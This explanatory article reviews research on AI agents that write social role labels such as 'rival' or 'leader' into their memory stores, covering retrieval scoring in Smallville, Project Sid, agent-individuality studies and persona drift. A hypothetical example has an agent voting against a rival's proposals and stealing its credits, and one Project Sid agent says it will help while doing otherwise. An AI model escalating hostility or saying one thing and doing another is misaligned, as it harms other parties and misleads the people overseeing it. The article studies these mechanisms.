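# Self-assigned social roles in agent memory and their effect on later behavior

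## How a role label enters an agent's memory and returns to its decisions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and a memory store, so it can act repeatedly without a human prompt each time. Some agents now run for days or weeks alongside other agents, and they may write down who they are and how they relate to the others, using words such as leader, partner or rival. A role label is a short stored description of an agent's social position or its relation to another agent. A label is self-assigned when the agent chose and wrote it itself, whereas the people running the system write an assigned role into the agent's instructions.

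Researchers have watched agents take up social positions since 2023, when a Stanford team filled a simulated town with 25 model-driven characters. By 2026, researchers were running small agent societies for about two weeks at a time. The worry about labels is that an agent that writes "rival" next to another agent's name may read that word again before every later decision about that agent. It is harder to establish whether the word affects those decisions, and the answer depends first on how language models receive text.

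### Why the label needs a store

A language model is a mathematical function whose parameters, or weights, are numbers that developers set during training. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write it as *f*(*p*) → *a*, where a prompt *p* goes in, an answer *a* comes out, and the parameters stay the same. Nothing from one call carries over to the next. A chatbot can answer a follow-up question sensibly because software pastes the earlier exchange into the new prompt.

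Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, so a developer sends the full conversation with each request. OpenAI also describes its text generation requests as stateless. Both companies offer options that store the conversation on their servers, which can look like memory inside the model. But with OpenAI's chained responses, the customer still pays for all the earlier text as input at every step, which suggests that the text passes through the model each time.

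According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer can write the model's earlier replies instead of sending back the ones it produced. The model keeps no private record to check them against, so a self-assigned label that the agent wrote yesterday and one that somebody else inserted under its name can be the same text in the same position.

The harness is the software that does the pasting. It builds the prompt, calls the tools, tracks the state of the task and starts the next round. After a few days the history outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one request, so the harness cannot include all of it. It keeps a memory store, text saved outside the model, and puts some or all of that text back into later inputs. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) attributes all of such memory's influence to this retrieval step, since the weights do not change. Designers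 can also update the weights by training on new experience, but van Duijn and colleagues judge that too slow for most applications.

### From a lost vote to a stored word

In a hypothetical example, Bram and Ada are two of the eight agents on a council. Bram proposes spending shared credits on a library. The motion fails by four votes to three, with Ada voting against it and one agent absent. The harness logs the motion, the vote count and the agents' names in plain text, with no mention of a rivalry.

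At the next call, the model receives that log and a list of tools, one of which saves a memory. Its output includes a request to save the sentence "Ada is my rival." One vote is weak evidence for that label, and the three other agents who voted the same way get no label. Researchers use the term "reflection" for a conclusion that an agent draws from its own memories and stores as a new memory.

Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a feature that lets the company's models keep files between conversations. The model requests a file operation, and the developer's application carries it out on storage that the developer controls. The application may decline the request, cut the text short or delete the file later, so someone who studies labels has to check both what the agent wrote and what the store holds.

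When Ada proposes a joint audit of the budget the next morning, the harness builds a new prompt. It may insert everything in the store, or it may search for the most relevant memories using a scoring formula like the Stanford team's. Anthropic's tool instead automatically adds an instruction for the model to look through its memory directory before doing anything else. If the search doesn't retrieve "Ada is my rival," the label has no direct effect on that turn, though it remains on disk.

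Suppose the sentence is retrieved and Bram votes against the audit. The word "rival" alone did not dictate that vote, because it is compatible with sabotage, courteous competition, and reading Ada's proposals more carefully than anyone else's. Gürcan and Challenger (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Social Agents* that bare role labels are too abstract to guide behavior without a fuller description of values, goals and limits. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but their point is a fair warning against assuming that every person or model acts out "rival" in the same way.

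Acting on the label can then create evidence for it. The harness stores Bram's vote against the audit. That vote also appears in Ada's prompt, and Ada opposes Bram's next motion. Bram's store now holds two opposing votes from Ada instead of one, and Bram's next reflection may read "Ada consistently works against me." The label helped produce the second vote, but nothing in the store distinguishes it from the first.

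Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, puts this loop into two lines:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The model π produces the action *a* at step *t* from the new input *x*, whatever the reading step *R* retrieves from memory *M*, and the current goals *g*. The updating step *U* then builds the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward *r*. Memory therefore shapes the action, and the action shapes the next memory. Du warns that a single bad write to memory can affect many later steps. In Du's example, an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain software call always fails will avoid the call, and so never collect the evidence that would correct it. Bram's case is similar, because an agent that avoids all joint work with Ada never sees Ada cooperate.

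Experiments show that stored memories can affect an agent's later decisions, though the evidence comes from tasks rather than social life. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that wrong records, once retrieved as examples, influence the current task, and that storing the resulting run can carry the error into later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a longer process. A stored rule shapes what the agent does, the records of what it did become material for new rules, and a new rule may repeat the old mistake. Deleting the first rule does not revise those records. Similarly, an operator could delete "Ada is my rival" but leave the records of hostile votes, from which the model might write the sentence again.

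Wang and colleagues also compared agents that kept only records of past attempts with agents that kept only the conclusions drawn from them. Across three models and three sets of test tasks, the agents with records succeeded more often in seven of the nine comparisons, by as much as 12 percentage points. In the other two, the gap was about a point or less. These results are a reason to treat stored conclusions as riskier than stored events, but they are weaker evidence for the feedback route. For that route, the paper reports associations between earlier and later rules and does not claim that amplification is inevitable.

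### Who writes a label, and where it sits

Bram's label had one author, but real systems mix several. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a simulated town that ten agents share for fifteen days. The people running the town gave each agent a profession and a paragraph about how to pursue it. The paragraph for the "resource strategist" advises using resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals," so that agent's input mentions having rivals before it has met anyone.

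The agents also label one another. Each can use a tool to declare its relationship to another agent, choosing from twenty types that include collaborator, best friend and rival. Every run starts with neutral relations, so all declarations are made during the run. These labels are only partly self-assigned, because the agent chooses from a list the operators wrote. A label is even less self-assigned when a fixed rule triggers a memory entry, such as a summary after a set number of turns, and the entry happens to include the word "rival".

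Other agents are the remaining source of role labels. Ada might tell the council that Bram is an obstructionist, and Bram might store the remark. In Emergence World, agents can send messages, post on a public billboard and share a memory with an agent at the same location. Once such a remark is stored, its origin is visible only if the harness recorded it. Du recommends that systems record a memory's origin and rank what a user stated above what an agent inferred.

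The label's location also matters, because the harness treats parts of the store differently. Emergence World rebuilds each agent's prompt at the start of every turn, and a label can appear in four places in that prompt.

| Place | Usual author | How it returns | In Emergence World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | The people running the system | Same text every turn | Profession and role description |
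| Relationship record | The agent, through a tool with set types | One entry per known agent | Type, level of trust, tone, number of interactions, reason |
| Free-text memories | The agent, in its own words | In a block of the prompt, or through a search | Dated memories; "soul" entries |
| Summaries | Software that condenses older text, often by calling a model | In place of the longer original | Condensed experiences and conversations |

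Relationship records are the easiest of these to study, because a program can count the entries and date each change. They can also add meaning to a label, since the Emergence World prompt sorts relations under headings such as "Close Bonds" and "Tensions." Free text can preserve the reason for a label and any doubt about it, but the wording varies, so a search may miss it. The "soul" entries are also free text, but the prompt introduces them as core truths that override all other context. If an agent moves "Ada is my rival" from its memories to its soul, the prompt gives the same sentence priority over everything else. Tests are needed to show whether a model follows that instruction.

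Summarizing an agent's memory can separate a role label from the events that justified it. Du describes how repeated condensing drops details that occur rarely, and estimates that a week of conversation may go through three rounds of it. A note that Ada opposed one library motion is one such detail. If Bram has used the word "rival" in a dozen later notes, the summaries will probably keep the word and drop the vote that prompted it, but if the word appears only once, it may be dropped instead.

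### Three questions for every case

A role label lasts only if it stays in the memory store and keeps reaching the model's input. An agent's failure to mention the label is poor evidence that it has gone. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in conversations, then looked for them in the stored memory, in ordinary replies, in answers to direct questions, and in the probabilities the model gave to right and wrong answers. Errors that had dropped out of ordinary replies could still show up in the other measures. Whether a label lasts is also a separate question from persona drift, a model's gradual move away from the character it started with, which can happen without a stored label.

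The relevant evidence for whether a role label changes an agent's behavior is the agent's choices, such as votes, payments, offers and refusals. Diary entries are not enough, because an agent may write bitterly about its rival and still vote for the rival's motion an hour later.

Escalation is a rise over time in the severity or frequency of harmful or costly acts. A single hostile vote is not escalation, and neither is one hostile vote every week. To tell whether a label led to escalation, an observer needs a series of acts and some idea of how the agent would have acted without the label. Whether a label lasts, whether it affects decisions, and whether it leads to escalation are separate questions. A label may last for weeks without any effect, or change one decision and then disappear. A label such as "partner" may also improve conduct.

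### Why the order of events does not settle the cause

Suppose Bram loses the vote on Monday, writes the "rival" label on Tuesday, votes down the audit on Wednesday, and steals Ada's credits on Friday. The label may not have caused the theft, even though it came first. The lost vote is also in Bram's memory store and might have led to the same conduct without the label. The model may already have been turning hostile on Tuesday, in which case the label described that change. Bram's instructions may have encouraged conflict from the start, or Ada may have done something on Thursday that would have provoked any agent. The cases that reach readers are also a skewed sample, because people who find a theft look back for a label, while few people check the labels that no theft followed.

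A better test runs the same decision with and without the label in the input and keeps everything else the same. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) builds on this idea. It counts a memory as useful only if inserting it into the model's input improves the answer, however closely the memory resembles the question. To test Bram, a researcher would present Ada's audit proposal many times in each condition, since a model's output can vary from run to run, and compare the votes. It would also help to include a version with a neutral sentence, such as "Ada is a council member," to separate the effect of the word "rival" from the effect of mentioning Ada at all.

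*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares memory research on brains and on models, identifies experimental access as the advantage of models, since researchers can alter a chosen component and rerun the system under controlled conditions. It finds no method that guarantees an edit free of side effects. In agents, the practical difficulty is often simply that the researcher deletes the sentence containing the role label from the memories but misses a copy in an earlier summary. Memory transplants, in which one agent receives another's stored memories, change far more at once, so they provide less evidence about the effect of any single word.

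A test of one decision also misses the label's effects through other agents. Xiao and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which an erroneous reply can affect later replies because the system stores it or because the user's next question assumes it is true. They prepared a correct and an incorrect version of the same reply, and independently varied which version went into memory and which was used to generate the next question. The error was therefore in neither path, in memory only, in the question only, or in both. In a follow-up test, repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, repairing the questions 27.5%, and repairing both 98.3%. The setting was factual dialogue and the models were small, so the percentages do not carry over to rivals on a council, but the experimental design does. Bram's label can affect later decisions through Bram's memory or through Ada's response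 to how Bram has behaved, so deleting the label from his memory does not remove Ada's distrust.

Repeating a run under the same conditions is harder with a whole society of agents. Emergence World feeds its agents live news and weather, and each agent's input depends on what nine others have just done. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report one representative run of each. They present their observations as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models. They note that operators can switch off the live feeds, which would bring repeated runs closer to a controlled comparison.

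## Relationships and jobs in Smallville and Project Sid

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a town of 25 characters that a Stanford team styled after the game The Sims. Bram stores conclusions and searches for them later, following the design of that town. The team wanted believable characters for games and for trying out social software, and each character had to stay consistent over days of simulated life.

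Smallville's agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, because OpenAI had opened GPT-4 only to invited developers. gpt-3.5-turbo is now outdated, but according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most agent memories that search stored text still use Smallville's scoring scheme.

### The memory stream

Park and colleagues wrote one paragraph about each agent, covering its job and relationships. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves his family, thinks his neighbor Sam Moore is kind, and is friends with his colleague Tom Moreno. The software split each paragraph at its semicolons and stored each piece as a separate memory. At the start, every role label in the town had therefore been assigned by the researchers, but it was stored in the same list that would later hold the agent's own conclusions.

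That list is called the memory stream. Each entry contains a sentence, when it was created and when it was last retrieved. Most entries are observations, which can be as mundane as "The refrigerator is empty."

Smallville works out a relationship from an agent's memories each time it needs one, rather than keeping a separate relationship record as Emergence World does. When John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the software searches John's memories twice, once with a question about his relationship with Eddy and once with a description of what Eddy is doing. The model writes a short summary of the results, which goes into the prompt used to decide whether John reacts and then into the prompt used to generate his first line of dialogue. Eddy's replies depend on a similar summary, which describes John as a caring father who is interested in Eddy's schoolwork.

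Such a search has a good chance of retrieving a sentence like "Ada is my rival," because the sentence closely matches a question about Bram's relationship with Ada.

The software handles an agent's description of itself differently. At regular intervals, it searches the agent's memory for its core characteristics, its current occupation and its feelings about its recent progress. The model summarizes the results, and the software includes that summary in many prompts until the next update. If the summary included "Bram leads the council", that statement would appear in prompts even when the situation had nothing to do with the council.

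### How retrieval keeps a label alive

Each search ranks the entries by recency, importance and relevance. Recency is 0.995ʰ, where *h* is the number of game hours since the entry was last retrieved. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the model assigns when the software stores the entry. In the prompt, brushing teeth is an example of a 1, and a breakup or a college acceptance is an example of a 10. Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to that of the query. The software calculates it by converting both texts to vectors and comparing their directions.

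score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

The weights α could favor one of the three, but Park and colleagues set them all to 1. The highest-scoring entries that fit in the context window go into the prompt.

Suppose Bram's council ran on this system. The model rated the importance of "Ada is my rival" at 8 when Bram stored it. An hour ago Bram recorded "Ada is refilling the coffee machine," which the model rated at 2. Ada now proposes an audit, and both memories have a relevance of 0.5. The table shows importance divided by 10 and omits a step from the paper that rescales each of the three numbers so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

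| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine | 1 | 0.995 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.695 |
| "Rival," retrieved every day | 24 | 0.887 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.187 |
| "Rival," not retrieved for ten days | 240 | 0.300 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.600 |

If no search retrieves the label, it ranks below the coffee machine memory after about 185 hours, or nearly eight days. But if council business brings up Ada every day, each search finds the label and resets its recency to 1. Its importance stays at 8 because the model rates each entry only once. The recency of the lost library vote is reset only if the searches find that record too. The prompt has room for many entries, so one trivial memory ranking above the label doesn't push it out, but a busy agent collects many trivial memories, and enough of them could.

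The rescaling makes the reset matter more. Suppose the label has gone 48 hours without a retrieval, longer than anything else in the stream, and importance scores in the stream range from 1 to 8. Rescaling changes the label's recency from 0.786 to 0 and its importance to 1. If the newest entry has a recency of 1, the coffee memory gets 0.98 for recency and 0.14 for importance, so it scores 1.12 before relevance is counted, while the label scores 1.00. Two days without a retrieval can therefore rank an important label below a trivial event, and a single retrieval raises the label's score to about 2.

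Agent toolkits differ on whether this clock starts at storage or at the last retrieval. LangChain's *How to use a time-weighted vector store retriever* describes a popular toolkit's retriever that also counts from the last retrieval, so frequently used entries stay "fresh." Mesa-LLM, a simulation toolkit modeled partly on Smallville, keeps the factor of 0.995 but counts from the moment of storage (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*), so daily retrieval would not keep Bram's label fresh. By default it also keeps only the latest 200 entries, so the label would eventually drop out. How long a label lasts can therefore depend on code that wasn't written with labels in mind.

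Smallville's formula does not factor in whether a label is hostile or friendly. Van Duijn and colleagues note that it gives criticism and praise the same priority when they are equally recent, relevant and important, whereas people give bad experiences more weight than good ones. They describe a variant that gives negative memories higher importance scores when they are stored. In that variant, "Ada is my rival" would tend to outrank "Ada is my partner."

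### Reflection

The software adds up the importance scores of an agent's latest events and starts a reflection when the total passes 150. This happened two or three times per game day. It takes about 50 events if their scores average 3, but only 19 if they average 8. An agent therefore draws more conclusions on a dramatic day than on a quiet one.

To begin a reflection, the model generates three questions from the agent's 100 most recent memories. One of the paper's examples is "What is the relationship between Klaus Mueller and Maria Lopez?" For each question, the software searches the agent's memories, including earlier reflections. The model then draws five insights from the results and cites the memories that support them. The software stores each insight as a new memory with pointers to the ones cited.

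The pointers improve on Bram's bare note because a researcher could follow them from "rival" back to a single vote. They help the model less. In a prompt that Park and colleagues print, an earlier reflection about Klaus's enjoyment of a book appears in the same numbered list as plain observations, with nothing to distinguish it from them. The model can treat the conclusion as one more fact, so a later reflection about Ada might cite an earlier one instead of the vote. The model may also rate "rival" as more important than the vote, in which case "rival" would be retrieved more often.

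Some evidence suggests that this hardening is slower than the mechanism implies. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which studies safety risks in agents with memory, includes a version of the Smallville design. Its retrieval logs contain mostly original observations and fewer reflections, which compete for retrieval with a much larger number of raw events.

Reflections changed how Smallville's agents talked about one another. With observations alone, Klaus chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor he met often but only in passing. He chose Maria when reflections were available, because they shared an interest in research.

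Park and colleagues also ran an ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They interviewed agents under four versions of the memory design and, as a fifth condition, asked crowdworkers to write answers in character. One hundred evaluators watched replays of the agents' lives and ranked the answers by believability. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings using a method designed for players of online games.

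| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full memory design | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. The researchers removed memories only for the interviews, after the agents had run for two days with the full design, so that every version would have the same past. The study therefore shows that stored conclusions make an agent's answers more convincing, but not whether the agents would have acted differently during those two days without them. The researchers also removed all reflections together, so the study cannot isolate the effect of any one.

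### Two days in the town

Park and colleagues asked each agent at the start and end of the simulation whether it knew of each of the others, and counted a relationship when both agents in a pair knew of each other. Network density, the share of possible pairs with such a tie, rose from 0.167 to 0.74. With 25 agents, that is an increase from about 50 to 222 of 300 possible pairs. The researchers checked positive answers against the memory stream and found that six of 453 answers had no basis in it. The measure counts friends, rivals and acquaintances alike, so it shows that agents stored knowledge about one another but not what kinds of relationships they formed.

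The clearest link between a label and an act involves an assigned label. Maria's character description mentioned a crush on Klaus. When Isabella, who ran the café, organized a Valentine's Day party, Maria invited Klaus, and both came. The crush lasted the two days and plausibly prompted the invitation, but no comparison run left it out. In another demonstration, a user typed a message as John's "inner voice," announcing that John would run against Sam in the local election. John decided to run and told his wife and son. Smallville came closest here to inserting a role and watching the result, but the message was also an order, so the demonstration can't show what the role of candidate would have done by itself.

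Agents' statements did not reliably predict their actions. Twelve agents were invited to the party and five attended. Of the seven who did not attend, three mentioned other commitments. The other four told the researchers they were interested but had made no plan to go.

Several of the failures that Park and colleagues report concern identity. Other agents suggested many ideas for the party that did not fit Isabella's character, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Isabella rarely refused, and gradually adopted the other agents' interests. When the researchers asked about English literature, Isabella replied, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!" Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the agents too polite and cooperative. Isabella's case is evidence against the idea that self-descriptions become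 more fixed over time, since this one changed in response to other agents' suggestions. It also suggests that gpt-3.5-turbo was a poor model for studying escalation, because its agents agreed so readily.

Other failures came from retrieval and from the model's general knowledge. Tom remembered planning to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but was unsure whether there was a party. Yuriko said that a neighbor named Adam Smith wrote *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the model's training and was prompted by the name alone. The word "rival" could likewise bring in associations that the agent has never recorded. Park and colleagues also warn that a carefully designed conversation might convince an agent that something happened when it did not.

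The two-day Smallville simulation took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars. Park and colleagues describe only one run, so we can't tell which friendships would form again in a second. They also didn't change a stored relationship and rerun the simulation from that point to see how the agents' later behavior would differ.

### Jobs in a Minecraft village

In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera tried to produce societies of agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and build. The groups ranged from ten to more than a thousand agents. Each agent ran ten software modules at once, including separate ones for memory, goals, speech and action, so an agent could say one thing and do another. In Altera's example, one agent asks another for a pickaxe, and the second answers "Sure thing!" while its action module sends it off exploring. Altera therefore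 had a central controller make the main decisions and pass them to the other modules.

The researchers put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes to see whether they would divide up work. None had a job, and all had the same personality traits, knew the same locations and received the same goal of surviving and creating an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds, each agent produced a one-sentence social goal based on the village's goal, its own traits, its current social goal and summaries of what others were doing. The agent then considered that sentence when making later decisions.

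After the runs, the researchers had GPT-4o infer roles from sets of five consecutive goals from each agent. It identified farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths. An agent classed as a farmer had not necessarily called itself one. It had written sentences such as "Focus on farming to ensure a stable food supply for the village." Such text is close to a self-assigned role, because the agent wrote it and read it back, but GPT-4o's classification was loose. Altera acknowledges that its example of an engineer, whose goal concerned advanced farming techniques, could also count as a farmer.

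Roles differed between agents, and most agents kept theirs for the whole run. At the stated pace, an agent could set 120 to 240 goals in 20 minutes, so keeping the same role involved a fair amount of repetition. Some of this repetition followed from the prompt, in which each agent was instructed to "keep the same subgoal" unless it had none or had already accomplished it. Agents could still change roles, and one went from breeding animals to gathering wood, stone and iron.

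The researchers then removed the social awareness module, which let agents form profiles of one another. Without it, the agents' roles became similar and no longer lasted. The researchers inferred these roles from social goals too, so the agents apparently still had the goal prompt. If so, an instruction to keep a goal was not enough to keep an agent in the same job, and knowing what others were doing helped. But removing the module took away a whole capacity, so the result does not show what would happen to a farmer who lost only the sentence about farming.

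The operators' wording also influenced which jobs appeared. Agents became scouts and strategists when Altera changed the village's goal to creating a military society, and curators and collectors when the goal was to create an artistic village. Neither pair of jobs appeared in the other kind of village, and the starting instructions differed only in the goal.

The agents' actions matched their roles. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, and guards crafted fences. Altera concludes that roles strongly determined what agents did. The match is good evidence that these agents acted on their stated goals, which Smallville's party guests did not always do. Still, a goal about farming and a trip to collect seeds could both result from the same earlier circumstances, such as standing next to a field. Altera could have separated the two explanations by giving a farmer a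 guard's goal partway through a simulation, but its three simulations per condition did not include that test.

Twenty minutes is also a short time to hold a job. The agents of 2024 lacked vision and had trouble with navigation, and 49 of them playing for four hours together collected only about a third of Minecraft's items. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes agents that completed the game after working toward that goal for more than a day. How long Altera's agents kept their jobs is therefore weak evidence of how long current agents would.

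Later findings differ on whether agents settle into roles. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports a stable division of labor without central coordination. Its measure of how fixed the division was leveled off at 0.972 when all agents had the same skills and at 0.985 when their skills were complementary. But *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found that groups of eight agents used 5,006 different role names, because they invented new specialties for each task. The type of work may explain part of the difference. Altera's villagers had one continuous goal and were told not to abandon their part of it, while agents given a new task have a reason to choose a role again.

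### Feelings and favors in Project Sid

Altera's agents also wrote summaries of one another, and two small experiments tested these summaries. In the first, an agent talked with three characters, one of whom, Lila, was affectionate, then annoyed, then affectionate again. The agent's view of Lila followed these changes across four repetitions, improving again when her affection returned. Without the social modules, the agent's summaries stopped tracking Lila's mood.

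In the second experiment, a chef agent had limited food and four hungry characters nearby. The researchers had given the characters varying degrees of affection or hostility toward the chef. Over six repetitions, the chef gave food selectively to the characters it thought valued it most. This is the most direct evidence from either project that an agent's view of another agent can affect its behavior, because the outcome was a transfer of food rather than an interview remark. However, the researchers varied the characters' feelings, not the chef's record of them. Friendly characters may have asked more pleasantly, and the chef might have responded to that without any stored judgment.

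A larger simulation followed 50 agents with distinct personalities for over four hours, or 12 days in the game. A model used the agents' summaries to score how each agent felt about the others from 0 to 10. It also scored how likeable each agent should be, given its assigned traits. Among agents whom at least five others had an opinion about, each extra point of likeability was associated with others' feelings being about 0.37 points warmer. Without the social modules, the figure was 0.16, and relationships were more neutral overall. The longer the agents interacted, the more closely their opinions matched personalities, so likes and dislikes became more distinct. Altera measured feelings in this run, not harmful acts, so the result is not evidence of escalation.

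One of Altera's measures treated religious conversion as permanent. In a run with 500 agents, 20 were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, with instructions to convert others. Altera counted any other agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert. Agents could move toward conversion but never back, so one that mentioned the religion once and then ignored it would have remained a convert to the end. The number of converts rose for more than two hours, but it could not have fallen under this rule.

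### Identical agents that grew apart

Smallville's agents began with different biographies, and Altera's villagers shared two personality traits. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) instead placed ten agents with no personalities, memories or task on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ten used the same small model, Llama 2, and differed only in name and position. At each of 100 steps, each agent sent a message to others within five squares, wrote a new summary of its situation, and moved or stayed put. The summary was the agent's entire memory, and each new one replaced the last.

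The researchers gave the agents a Myers-Briggs personality test, which sorts people into 16 types, at the start and again after 100 steps. On the first test, nine agents had the same type and the tenth differed by one letter. On the second, the agents had five different types. Four had a type that the researchers associate with orderly and loyal followers, and three had one that they associate with confident leaders. Every agent used the same weights, so the differences in their answers had to come from the text in their prompts or from chance variation in the model's output.

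The test is crude because the agents started near the midpoint on three of its four scales, where a few changed answers are enough to produce a different type. Takata and colleagues' control condition is more informative. They repeated the simulation ten times at each of several message ranges, including zero, at which no agent could hear another. Agents that could communicate developed more types than agents that could not, but the same leader-like type was the most common in every condition. Agents could therefore be classified as "commanders" without hearing from any other agent, which suggests that the label came partly from the model.

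The same three researchers later studied agents in a version of the El Farol Bar problem, in which going to a bar is worthwhile only if it isn't too crowded. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) reports that some social roles emerged, including that of an agent who spread encouragement. But a single agent could produce different kinds of message at different steps, which the researchers interpret as adaptation to the situation rather than a fixed role. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents over a longer period and found that their writing became easier to tell apart. One became the agent that others addressed most, another contacted others most often, and a third stayed at the edge of the group. These positions were identified by counting messages, so an agent could hold one without its memory containing any word for it.

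Takata and colleagues print one memory that contains a self-assigned role. Agent0 suggested looking for a hidden treasure at step 10 and described a strange pattern in some trees at step 16, though the grid contained neither treasure nor trees. At step 100, Agent0's memory still described an alliance of ten agents searching for the treasure, with Agent0 proposing to lead the investigation of the trees and the agents agreeing to rotate the leadership. The invented mission had remained in the memory through more than 80 rewritings, probably partly because neighbors kept mentioning it.

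It is unknown whether the role of lead investigator affected the agent's later behavior. The researchers varied how far messages traveled but did not change the agents' memories, and an agent that can only talk and walk around an empty grid has few ways to act like a leader.

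## How long a model keeps the persona it is given

A persona is the character a model presents, which depends on its training, instructions and history. Persona drift is the move away from that character. In Smallville, Isabella took up other agents' interests within two days, although the researchers had stored a description of her character in her memory. Drift matters for role labels because a label can outlast the behavior it describes. For example, Bram's memory could still contain "Bram leads the council" long after Bram had stopped proposing motions or settling disputes.

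### Measuring drift

To measure drift, researchers record how a model behaves at the start, repeat the measurement later and compare the two. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating conversations between model-driven characters, does this with probe questions. A character answers the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and at several points during it. Software then compares each later answer with the first, using vectors as Smallville's relevance score did:

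Driftₜ = d(emb(rₜ), emb(r₀))

Here *r*₀ is the answer before the conversation, *r*ₜ is the answer at turn *t*, and emb converts text to a vector. The cosine distance *d* is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. This formula measures any change in meaning, including reasonable ones, such as a character having new concerns after quarreling with a friend.

Probes also measure only how a model answers when asked. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, instead had other models rate how a character behaved in ordinary conversation. Earlier studies had found that models could still answer in persona when asked, even after the persona had faded from their unprompted behavior. Whether a study finds drift can therefore depend on the measure it uses.

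### Two chatbots and eight rounds

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with a simple test that needed no judge. Two copies of the same chatbot talked to each other under different system prompts, which are the instructions operators place at the beginning of the input. One prompt might be "Always reply in French," and the other an instruction to be very happy.

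The two copies talked for eight rounds. In each round, the researchers then replaced the message the tested copy had received with a probe question and generated a new answer. For the French instruction, the probe could be "What do you do in London as a tourist?" A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating the probability that it was in French. The probes didn't affect the original conversation because the researchers inserted them into a duplicate.

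The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, which covered characters, languages, facts to remember and answer formats. Across 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts, Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better, but its stability still dropped by 10%. The tested copy of Llama also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. Isabella may have picked up her new interests in Smallville in a similar way.

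Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, an attention head, one of many such components in the network, distributes weights that add up to 1 over all the earlier tokens. The share that goes to the system prompt is

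π(t) = Σ αₜ,ᵢ, summed over the tokens *i* of the system prompt

where αₜ,ᵢ is the weight on token *i* when the model produces token *t*. If the weights were equal, a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 2,000, in a smooth decline. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share instead stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between one reply and the next. The researchers call this attention decay.

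Li and colleagues also explain the pattern mathematically, using a simplified version of the network. In it, text the model generates stays close to the region of vector space that the system prompt occupies, while text from someone else widens that region. On this account, a long monologue would weaken a persona less than a long conversation. But the theory leaves out several parts of a real network, and the published plot of attention decay comes from one attention head in 12 conversations. They treat the link between attention decay and drift as a hypothesis.

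If fading attention to the system prompt causes drift, restoring that attention should reduce it. The researchers' method, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power *k* between 0 and 1 and scales down the rest to match. With *k* at 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. They compared this with a simpler method, which repeats the system prompt before the user's messages with a chosen probability. Either method can reduce a model's other abilities, so they made the comparison at equal losses on a general knowledge test.

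Split-softmax and repetition both made Llama 2 70B follow its instructions more consistently. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later, although repetition used up much of the context window. The success of split-softmax fits the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because extra attention could strengthen an instruction regardless of what had weakened it.

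### Larger models and invented biographies

Models also drift when nobody has given them a persona. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal questions taken from a psychology experiment on how strangers become close. The agents filled in 14 questionnaires after the 12th, 24th and 36th questions. The questionnaires produced 40 scores for traits such as extraversion, empathy and attachment anxiety, and the researchers tested whether each score had changed.

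| Model | Scores with no significant change, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 19 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 20 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 |

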